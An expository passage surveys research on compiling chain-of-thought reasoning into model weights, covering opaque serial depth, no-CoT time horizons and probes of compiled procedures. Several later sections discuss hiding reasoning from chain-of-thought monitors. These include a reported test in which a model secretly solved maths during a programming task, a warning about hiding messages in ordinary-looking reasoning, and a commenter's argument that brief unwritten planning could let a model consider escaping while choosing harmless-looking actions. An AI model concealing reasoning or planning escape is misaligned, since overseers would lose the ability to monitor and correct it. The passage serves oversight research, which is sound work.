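Compilation failed on school mathematics. The written chain of thought reached 52.8%, while the compiled model scored 7.1%, slightly below the untrained model's direct answers. About 43% of the 7,461 training answers were wrong, because they were majority answers from an unreliable process. Bad training data can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had learned to reproduce those answers would still have been right more than half the time. The model also failed despite training for 5,000 steps, far more than any of the others. Taking the majority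 of ten answers raised its score only to 7.4%. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of reasoning that mathematics requires, and the limited computation in one forward pass is probably part of the reason.

### Moving the written steps into the layers

A student that sees only questions and answers has to work out the steps between them itself. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, gave the student more help by saving the teacher's activations while it wrote its working. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token, so the activations of a teacher with L layers that writes T tokens of working form a grid of L × T vectors. Training has three stages.

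1. A student learns to give the answer from L of the teacher's vectors, one for each layer. The researchers take them from the diagonal of the grid, so that lower layers receive vectors from early in the working and higher layers receive vectors from later on.
2. A second network, called the emulator, learns to predict these vectors from the question alone. If z_l is the teacher's vector for layer l and ẑ_l the prediction, training minimises Σ_l ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖².
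3. The researchers connect the two networks and train them together on final answers.

In use, the emulator produces its L vectors in one pass through its layers, and the student then writes the answer. For the product of two five-digit numbers, the language model GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, has to compress about 75 tokens of the teacher's working into 24 vectors. The choice of vectors also affected accuracy. In a test on four-digit numbers with GPT-2 Small, taking the vectors along the diagonal gave 100% accuracy, whereas taking them all from the first token of the working gave 29.9%.

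Word problems were also difficult because they often have several correct solutions. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write "30 + 25" or "25 + 30". The loss in stage 2 pushes the emulator towards the average of the two sets of activations, which matches neither calculation. The researchers therefore had the emulator predict several alternatives, each linked to a token in the teacher's working. For GPT-2 Small, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 11.2% to 20.2%.

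The results below are for GPT-2 Medium. The numbers in brackets give the speed relative to a model that answers directly.

| Task | Direct answer | Implicit reasoning | Written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 76% (1.00) | 96% (0.69) | 100% (0.17) |
| Five-digit multiplication | 2% (1.00) | 96% (0.73) | 100% (0.14) |
| School mathematics | 17% (1.00) | 22% (0.66) | 44% (0.08) |

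On five-digit multiplication, the implicit model was about five times as fast as one that wrote out its working, and its accuracy was only four percentage points lower. On school mathematics, it was about eight times as fast but gave half as many correct answers. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers instead of 24, reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication, so the number of layers seems to matter. The method also needed about 808,000 examples for each multiplication task and 378,000 for school mathematics, most of which GPT-4 generated.

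The third stage made the emulator's predictions unintelligible, which the table doesn't show. Because the emulator's alternatives were linked to tokens, the researchers could translate its predictions back into words. Before the third stage, these words resembled the teacher's written steps, but the system solved only 9.4% of the mathematics problems. Afterwards it solved 21.9%, but the words no longer made sense. When the researchers left the emulator unchanged and trained only the student, accuracy reached just 13.0%, so most of the improvement came from letting the emulator depart from the teacher's readable steps. Deng and colleagues list the lack of transparency as a limitation of their method.

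Deng later worked with Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber on a simpler approach that removes the written steps gradually. For 12 × 3, a model might first learn to write "6 + 30" before the answer, then train with part of that working removed, and finally train on the answer alone. According to Yu and colleagues, gradual removal can make a model much more accurate than training without it, but still less accurate than a model that writes out its chain of thought.

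Other methods let the model still reason in steps, but without words. Coconut (2024) feeds the last layer's activations back into the network in place of the next token. CODI (2025) trains one model to answer both with written steps and with wordless ones, and trains the activations just before the answer to match. SIM-CoT (2025) adds a second network, used only in training, that reconstructs each written step from the corresponding wordless one. These methods save less than answering at once, because each wordless step still needs a forward pass. But they are faster than writing the steps out, because one or two passes can replace a written step that can take a dozen tokens.

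### Compiling some of the reasoning and keeping the rest

Developers can train a model on the full reasoning for some questions and only the final answer for others. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) did this in *NaturalThoughts*, where they trained small models on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes long chains of thought. One way they divided the questions was to compare DeepSeek-R1's answers with those of Llama-3.3-70B, a large model that answers without a long chain of thought. If the two models disagreed, the researchers counted the question as hard and kept the full reasoning. Otherwise, they kept only the answer.

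Each training question also ended with an instruction either to think carefully or to answer directly, so a user can ask the student for either kind of response or let the kind vary with the question. The researchers report that training on both kinds gives a better balance between accuracy and the number of tokens than training on only one. It also keeps written reasoning for many of the questions where people would most want to check it. But agreement between two models is an imperfect sign that a question is easy, because both may make the same mistake. The student would then learn the wrong answer with no written reasoning where a reader might find the error.

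In all these examples, the student trains on responses the teacher wrote. In the on-policy methods of 2026, the student trains on responses it wrote itself, so it also learns how to continue from its own mistakes, which may never appear in a teacher's polished responses.

Developers also choose whether to keep the reasoning when they compile written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts a response, criticises it against a principle, and revises it. Anthropic then trains the model on the revised response without the criticism. A second training stage rewards responses that a model prefers when it compares them using the principles. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model receives a written safety policy and reasons about how the policy applies to a request before responding. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt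 and trains the model on both the reasoning and the response.

Only deliberative alignment keeps a written trace. Under both methods, people can still read the principles, but they can't tell from them which principle led to a particular refusal. A model trained with deliberative alignment may name the relevant rule in its chain of thought, though the doubts about faithfulness apply to that trace too. Developers can also compile reasoning into a program that people can read and run, which has its own drawbacks.

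### When does compilation pay for itself?

Compilation costs money at the start and saves money on each later query. Let F be the cost of training, c_s the cost of a slow answer and c_f the cost of a fast one. The developer recovers the training cost after

N = F / (c_s − c_f)

queries. Suppose, with invented prices, that a slow answer costs $0.10, a compiled answer costs $0.001, and training costs $50,000. Each query then saves $0.099, so the developer breaks even after about 505,000 queries. A service with 10,000 queries a day would get there in 51 days. If the developer replaced the model every 30 days, however, each version would save only $29,700 before its retirement, and compilation would lose money.

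Producing the training data can cost more than the training itself. Running the slow process eight times on each of 100,000 questions, to find a majority answer, would cost $80,000 at the same price. If the $50,000 doesn't include this, the total rises to $130,000 and the break-even point to about 1.3 million queries.

Some questions may still need the slow process. If the service runs the compiled model on every query and then sends 20% of them to the slow process, the average saving per query falls from $0.099 to $0.079, and recovering the original $50,000 training cost would take about 633,000 queries.

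Mistakes can matter more than any of these costs. Let δ be the increase in the error rate after compilation and e the average cost of an error. The saving per query is then c_s − c_f − δe. If the compiled model is wrong two percentage points more often and each mistake costs $5, the extra mistakes cost $0.10 per query, slightly more than the $0.099 saved, so the developer would not break even at any number of queries. In the coin task, where accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, compilation would save money at these prices only if a mistake cost less than about $6.60. The compiled judge agreed with people more often than the slow process did, so δ would be negative and the saving would exceed c_s − c_f.

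## How much reasoning fits into one pass through the network?

The break-even calculation assumes that the compiled model can do the task, but the model that Yu and colleagues trained on school mathematics couldn't. A network has to finish any reasoning it doesn't write out within a fixed number of layers, which limits how much of a slow process anyone can compile into its weights.

### Steps that have to wait for each other

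Each layer of a network works on the output of the layer below, so a network with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers of calculation in sequence before it picks a token. Each layer does a great deal in parallel, handling thousands of numbers for each token in the text, but it can't use results from the layers above it. Attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens, doesn't remove this limit, because it gives a layer access only to what lower layers computed for those tokens.

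A model can get past the depth limit of a single pass by writing out its reasoning. Each token it picks goes back in at the bottom of the network, so the first layer can use a result that took all 100 layers to produce. If the model writes and rereads 1,000 tokens, the longest chain of calculation runs through 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 layers. This is why Korbak and colleagues argue that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text. However, a choice among 150,000 possible tokens carries only about 17 bits, far less than the activations behind it.

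The simplest example is a two-hop question, such as "In which town was the composer of *Boléro* born?" The model has to find the name Ravel before it can recall his birthplace. In a single pass, the second recall must happen in a later layer than the first. If a network can recall birthplaces only in its early layers but doesn't find the name until the middle ones, it will fail even though its weights store both facts. If it writes "Ravel" first, the early layers can use the name in the next pass.

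The number of steps a person would write down can be a poor guide to the depth a problem needs. In the permutation puzzle from the 2018 amplification experiments, someone who follows item x through 64 repetitions of the rearrangement σ makes 64 lookups, each needing the result of the last. But a network could combine σ with itself for all 64 items at once to get σ², combine σ² with itself to get σ⁴, and continue this way to reach σ⁶⁴ in six rounds. This takes 384 lookups instead of 64, but only six sequential steps.

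The tree of 19,531 questions can also be fairly shallow. If everyone in the tree asks all five subquestions at once, the longest chain has only 13 steps: six rounds of splitting, one of answering at the bottom, and six of combining the replies. A network would still need the capacity to do 15,625 pieces of work in parallel. If each subquestion depends on the reply to the one before, however, the chain can run through the entire tree. So a broad tree that is too large for almost anyone to read may need less depth than an easily checked page of algebra.

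### What the theory of circuits proves

Complexity theorists study this limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. If each gate has its own processor, depth determines how long the calculation takes, however many gates there are.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) draws on earlier theory, including work by Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Those earlier results concern transformers, the standard design for language models, and show that a circuit of limited depth can compute whatever a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth is either constant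 or grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. Even if the depth grows, increasing the input from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles it.

If certain widely believed conjectures are true, there are problems that an ordinary program can solve in a reasonable number of steps but that no reasonably sized circuit with depth proportional to log n can solve. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, where each action changes the odds of what happens next. If so, a transformer that writes nothing before its answer must fail at such planning once the problems are large enough. Each token it writes first would give it another pass.

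The theorems describe how depth has to grow with the size of the problem, so they don't give the size at which a particular network starts to fail. They can't show that a 100-layer model is unable to plan twenty moves ahead. They also don't rule out memorisation on small problems. A 20-bit input has only about a million possible values, and a large model could store the answer to each.

A network can also fail at tasks within its theoretical limits, because training may not find a shallow circuit even when one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that multiplication has circuits of logarithmic depth, but GPT-2 Medium failed at five-digit products when Deng, Prasad and colleagues trained it on answers alone. Much of its difficulty was apparently in learning the method, since a network of similar depth could carry it out after learning from a teacher model's activations.

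### Measuring the stretch nobody can read

Counting layers is a rough way to measure depth, because designers don't agree on what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, instead count elementary operations. They define the depth of a network that computes a function f as

Depth(f) = min_C max_P Length(P),

where C is any circuit that computes f with a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of weights, and P is any path through C. The limit on size excludes a giant table of every possible input and output.

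Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because separate pairs can be added at the same time. For example, a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a total depth of 9 steps. The first hidden layer takes 2, for a multiplication and a threshold. The second takes 4, for a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a threshold. The output takes 3, for a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

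Opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of such steps between points that people can read. If u is a readable point, such as a written token, and f^u is the function that computes it from earlier readable points, then

opaque serial depth = max_u Depth(f^u).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate at most 4,490 steps for Google's 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-weight model, each at its maximum text length. The larger model has 27 times as many weights but is only about 2.6 times as deep. These figures are upper bounds, because somebody might find a shallower circuit that does the same computation.

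A network's design can matter far more than its size. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the activation vectors. O means that the formula gives the rate of growth without constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | Every token is readable, so an unreadable stretch lasts one pass |
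| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) | Activations also carry results from one token to the next |
| Wordless reasoning for K steps | O(KL(log T + log D)) | Nothing readable appears until all K passes are over |
| Memory that stores activations | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Each use can build on unreadable work from earlier uses |

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 23,571, compared with 21,235 for a similar Gemma 4 model, assuming people can read the intermediate drafts. If they can't, the depth is roughly 48 times greater, because the calculation used 48 steps.

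*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training a model to decide whether its tokens count as readable. A token counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text or other media that people understand, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output without such meanings or modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Tokens that meet these conditions still count as readable after ordinary later training, even if the chain of thought becomes garbled. A low opaque serial depth score therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that began as ordinary language, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can still follow them.

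For a standard transformer with L layers, activation vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole chain is about 8.6 million steps long, but no unreadable stretch exceeds 8,600. If it reasons for 1,000 steps in its activations instead, all 8.6 million are unreadable.

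By this count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. However, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi-K3's depth somewhat concerning, but attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to a flaw in their measure, which gives full weight to long sequences of operations that do very little computing.

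### Compilation fills the depth that is already there

Training a model to skip written steps doesn't raise its opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the method of Deng, Choi and Shieber, which gradually removes the written steps, leaves the forward pass as deep as before. The model just does more of the reasoning within it. So a model can learn to do a slow process without writing out the steps only if the process, or some shortcut to the same answers, fits into the available layers. Otherwise it has to keep writing or it will make mistakes.

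The gap between GPT-2 Medium and the shallower GPT-2 Small on five-digit multiplication is consistent with this. But GPT-2 Medium also has more weights and longer activation vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

A depth figure can also fail to reflect skills that a student model learned from its teacher. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model might learn skills from a deep one that it would not have discovered by itself, or could not have learned while people were monitoring its outputs, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. They suggest that developers disclose whether they distil from models with high opaque depth, because the student's architecture would not show this.

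### What models solve without writing

Since depth only sets an upper limit, researchers also test how much reasoning a model can do within it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results for 37 benchmarks, 31 with single-token answers and six with longer ones. The researchers set Astra's reasoning effort to low and used a system prompt that told it to answer immediately. In their follow-up runs on 71,000 samples with the same settings, it used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares some of its accuracies with those of an earlier OpenAI model.

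| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The chained lookups extend the two-hop question to up to ten hops, and Astra made no mistakes at any length. Ten dependent steps therefore fit into one pass, at least when each step is simple. Astra's weak results on Sudoku and KenKen may be because these puzzles need deeper search, since a solver often has to try a number, follow the consequences and backtrack. But the benchmark doesn't test that explanation, and crosswords are hard for other reasons.

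To compare models across tasks, researchers use a no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. They estimate it by fitting a curve to the results. With t as the time a person needs, the curve in the post is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p(t) is the chance of success after correcting for lucky guesses, h is the time horizon and k determines how quickly success declines on longer tasks.

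The fit was poor for Astra, because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks. On the 31 single-token benchmarks, the best fit was h = 2.5 hours and k = 0.276. Taken literally, this curve implies that Astra could answer about a third of questions that take a person 32 hours, which is hard to believe. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all ten. The estimated horizon fell to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour.

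One commenter objected that the second estimate largely reflects the assumed zeros, and said that a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would not be surprising. The researchers replied that Astra already does poorly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would probably fail on longer versions. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, the middle estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The commenter preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. That seems the safer reading. The corresponding estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a range from under one minute to 62 minutes, so even the size of the increase is uncertain. The table is firmer evidence that unwritten reasoning has improved, because it doesn't depend on imaginary tasks.

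The time a person takes to solve a problem is also a loose measure of how many dependent steps it requires. Someone may spend half an hour on a competition problem because they don't know a theorem that reduces it to two lines, while a model that has learned the theorem needs only those two lines.

The number of positions available for calculation can limit unwritten work, as depth does. In another test, the researchers added a list of counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the end of each prompt. The numbers carry no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel. They add no sequential passes, because the model doesn't write them. Adding 500 numbers raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%. Accuracy on most other tasks changed little, and on one it fell. Text can therefore help a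 model reason even when a reader could learn nothing from it.

### How far GPT-6 Astra has moved the limit

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a separate estimate for mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra had a no-CoT time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition problems, almost nine times the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

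AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the figure. Contamination means that test problems, or close copies, were in the training data, so the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Even a modest amount would matter. Suppose Astra could work out 40% of half-hour problems but had memorised the answers to one in six. Its score would be 1/6 + 5/6 × 40% = 50%, which would put the measured horizon at half an hour even though the true one was shorter. AISI also had limited time for testing and couldn't complete any tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools.

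The LessWrong researchers' own set of 897 competition problems gave a central estimate of 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41, so the two results agree. Leaked competition problems could have affected both results, but they are a less convincing explanation for Astra's gains on chained lookups and visual puzzles.

A change in architecture may account for some of the improvement. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently altered its models so that they can think for longer before generating each token of their chain of thought. Press reports identify the technique as recurrent depth, in which the network runs some of its layers more than once in the same pass. A block of 60 layers that runs twice is as deep as an ordinary network of 120 layers, and a developer can run the block eight times without adding any weights.

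Astra appears to use little of this freedom. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so they think it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as those models. They equate a doubling with years of ordinary growth, so this would be a large step, but still far short of what wordless reasoning over a long text allows. Outsiders can't check any of these figures, because OpenAI doesn't publish the architecture.

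Nobody has shown how much of Astra's increase in unwritten reasoning comes from depth. In November 2026 the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on an OpenAI study of how training had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study found that newer models increasingly solve difficult tasks without detailed notes. It attributed their lower transparency partly to greater ability, but also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. If this is right, developers have some control over the trend. The article gives no figures for the size of each effect.

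Astra has not yet managed to hide longer reasoning. OpenAI selected mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming job. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always caught it. This supports the theoretical expectation that reasoning too long for one pass has to appear somewhere. However, the monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to recognise than, say, a biased judgment about a transit plan.

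Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that even four minutes of unwritten planning would be enough for a model to consider escaping and choose actions that look harmless, and that it could do this any number of times. The architecture makes it hard to combine these stretches into a long plan, because a conclusion formed in the top layers can reach the bottom layers of the next pass only through the token the model writes. But the model may not need to write out the plan, because an innocent word or a completed action can be enough for a later pass to continue from. Astra also has much more control than earlier models over what its written reasoning contains, so a reader may learn less from the text between passes.

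## Does the compiled model follow the same steps or only reach the same answers?

If a compiled model carried out the slow process's steps inside its layers, the slow process would still describe how the model works. A city official could read the slow process's old transcripts about transit and learn roughly how the fast model compares a new pair of designs. But distillation normally trains a model only to match outputs, so the model may learn any procedure that gives the right answers on the training questions. To find out which procedure it has learned, researchers have to test it on unusual questions or examine its activations.

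### Two procedures that agree in training

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and a procedure is a way of working the outputs out. Many procedures can compute the same function. Suppose that the training questions look like this:

a = 3, b = a + 4, c = b − 2. What is c?

The slow process finds b = 7 and then c = 5. A shortcut ignores the letters and adds up the numbers with the signs in front of them, so 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. The two procedures agree on every question of this kind, with any number of steps, as long as no letter has a minus sign in front of it. They disagree on this one:

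a = 3, b = a + 4, c = 10 − b. What is c?

The slow process gives 10 − 7 = 3, while the shortcut gives 3 + 4 + 10 = 17. Even when their answers match, a transcript of the slow process doesn't accurately describe the shortcut, because the shortcut never computes b.

If the cheaper design won in almost every training example, the transit model could similarly learn to always choose it and still match nearly all of H's verdicts. The transcripts about ridership and tunnel risk would then describe deliberation that the model doesn't perform.

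Researchers look for intermediate results such as b with three main tools. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a value from the model's activations. The logit lens passes activations from a middle layer through the network's output stage to see which answer would rank highest if the network stopped there. Both can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. A researcher runs the model on two questions that differ in one detail, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats such swaps as a way to test which causal mechanism a network uses. If an activation stands for b in the first question above, replacing it with one that stands for b = 9 should change the answer from 5 to 7.

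Patching has limits too. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites methodological work showing that patching results depend on the pair of questions, the size of the patched piece and the measure of success. A positive result shows that the patched activation contributes to the answer in that set-up, but leaves much of the model's algorithm unexplained.

### Multiplication by columns instead of rows

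*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a compiled procedure. It examines a tiny network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers through Deng, Choi and Shieber's training method, which gradually removes the written working. The network has two layers, each with four attention heads (attention operations that run side by side), and it got every test product right. When trained on questions and answers alone, a network of the same design and one with 12 layers each got fewer than 1% right. The small network that failed still got about 81% of digits right, but it never learned most of the middle ones.

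The written working adds one row for each digit of the second number. For 8,331 × 5,015, it starts with 8,331 × 5 = 41,655 and adds 8,331 × 10 = 83,310, for a running total of 124,965. It then adds a row of zeros for the hundreds digit and finally 8,331 × 5,000 = 41,655,000, for a total of 41,779,965.

The trained network appears to work by columns. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero. Each digit cₖ of the product follows from

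sₖ = Σ_{i+j=k} aᵢbⱼ, ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋,

where rₖ is the carry into the next column and r₋₁ = 0. For the hundreds digit in the example, the relevant products are 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The carry from the tens column makes 19, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 1.

In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, and the network stores information about their product at that point in the text. Heads in the second layer then collect the pairs needed for a given column. These attention links form a small tree for each answer digit. A probe could read ĉₖ much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed.

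So people can understand the compiled procedure, but it isn't the one in the written working. Checking the rows would mean checking steps that the network may never take. This conclusion is tentative because Bai and colleagues call their analysis partial and don't report searching for the row totals, which the network might also contain. Their evidence for the tree is the heads' attention patterns, averaged over 1,000 test problems, and they don't report disabling those attention links to see which answers change.

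They also trained a network without any written working, adding a loss term that rewarded it for predicting ĉₖ. It reached 99% accuracy and formed a similar tree, but one of its heads also attended at once to all the digits a column needs. Two networks with almost the same accuracy can therefore differ internally, even on a task as rigid as multiplication.

Bai and colleagues say ordinary training fails because it cannot link digits that are far apart in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits are far apart only because they are written in a single line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. On this view, the layout of a problem helps determine which procedures a network can easily learn.

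### A chess network that looks ahead

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that was not built for research, learned from the results of an earlier version's searches and chooses a move in one pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers future moves within that pass. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. The best line in each puzzle includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

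The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, which makes patching easier to interpret. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. In one of the middle layers, patching the square where the player's move after the immediate one would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares, not counting the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, averaged only 0.55.

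A single attention head seemed to carry information from the later move back to the present one. Setting one value in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also predicted the player's next move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

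This is good evidence that some look-ahead survived compilation, but not that the network runs Leela's search. Jenner and colleagues tested for one line of moves and did not examine whether the network compares several, as the search does. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and some evidence of alternative lines, though both depended heavily on the position. The original study also used only hard puzzles that the network had solved, so its results can't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

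The network can also look ahead successfully and then play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used a version of the logit lens to see which move each layer favoured. It collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still there, and patching showed that they affected the output. But 87.3% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead.

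The researchers suspected that the last layers had learned a general bias toward safety. To test this, they shifted the activations in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

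Sandmann and colleagues also took the puzzles the network got wrong and ran the search that had produced its training data on them. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move. The search transcript would therefore match part of what the network computes in these positions but fail to predict the move it plays. Finding the slow process's steps inside a compiled model doesn't guarantee that those steps determine its answer.

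### Wordless steps that hold intermediate results

CODI reasons in steps that are not put into words. If the slow process describes what a compiled model does, that should be relatively easy to show in CODI, because its training matches activations as well as answers and researchers know where to look for each step.

Suppose a club has 4 members, 2 more join, and every member then brings 3 friends. The written working would be 4 + 2 = 6, 6 × 3 = 18 and 6 + 18 = 24. On problems of this form, a CODI version of the small language model Llama 3.2 1B stores the first result in the third of its six latent vectors and the second result in the fifth. Replacing one of these vectors with an average from other problems with the same intermediate value leaves accuracy unchanged. An average from problems with a different value lowers accuracy and sometimes produces the answer that the new value implies.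 The model therefore uses these numbers roughly as they are used in the written working. *Scratchpad Thinking*, another study of CODI, found that the wordless steps alternate between storing numbers and calculating with them.

The resemblance weakens on longer chains. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on sequences of the form

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50),

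where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is 55 mod 50 = 5, and the answer s₃ is 21. On problems of this length, the logit lens found s₂ at all six wordless steps. But when the researchers changed x₂ and then restored the original activations at one step at a time, only the early steps brought back the correct answer. Restoring a later step had no effect, although s₂ was still readable there. The last input took a more direct route and joined the calculation just before the answer.

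With three multiplications, both intermediate results appeared in the activations. With four or more, usually only the last one or two did. Liang and Pan explain this by how much the model needs to remember about earlier results. Multiplying by 25 modulo 50, for instance, gives only 0 or 25, so the model only needs to remember whether the earlier result was odd. When the modulus is a prime number such as 53, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different earlier results distinct. In those harder cases, the intermediate results largely disappeared from the activations and accuracy dropped. A step-by-step transcript would therefore describe CODI fairly well on short chains, but on longer ones it would list steps that the model seems to compress or skip.

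Sometimes the wordless steps have almost no effect on the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut them short in CODI and in Coconut, a similar model. On two sets of logic questions, both models almost always gave the same answer with no wordless steps as with all six. Earlier work had suggested that the steps searched many possibilities in parallel. To separate the effects of the steps and the training, the researchers trained one model to answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning wordlessly. Wordless reasoning then had almost no advantage over answering directly on these questions, so the earlier gains probably came from training on written reasoning.

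The steps did matter for school mathematics, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the numbers in a known correct solution appeared in the right order among the ten most likely tokens at each step. The share of correctly answered problems in which they found a complete solution reached 65% to 93%, depending on the model. Because the right numbers could appear among ten candidates by chance, they also searched for solutions to unrelated problems as a baseline.

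They then tried to recover the reasoning without already knowing a correct solution. They guessed what a step encoded and checked whether the step changed as expected when they modified the question. This worked for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. The slow process is therefore less reliable as a description when the answer is wrong, which is when the reader most needs an explanation. Failing to recover the reasoning might at least be a sign that the answer is doubtful.

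### What happens when the premises change order

A model can learn the intended steps for one way of writing a problem and fail to apply them to another. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, tested two models on chains of additions and subtractions. One was a 7-billion-weight Mistral model trained by the gradual method to internalise written working, and the other was Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary language model prompted to answer at once. Yu then reversed the order of the equations or divided all the numbers by ten.

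| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trained to internalise steps | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, trained to internalise steps | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, told to answer at once | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen, told to answer at once | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

Qwen models that wrote out their steps, including one with only 1.5 billion weights, scored nearly 100% on every version. A developer who used this slower process to predict the Mistral model's behaviour would therefore have expected the changes to cause almost no drop in its score.

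Yet the Mistral model did follow the steps on the original problems. Probes showed each intermediate result appearing in a later layer than the previous result. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before finishing. When the equations were in reverse order, the probes found only the starting value.

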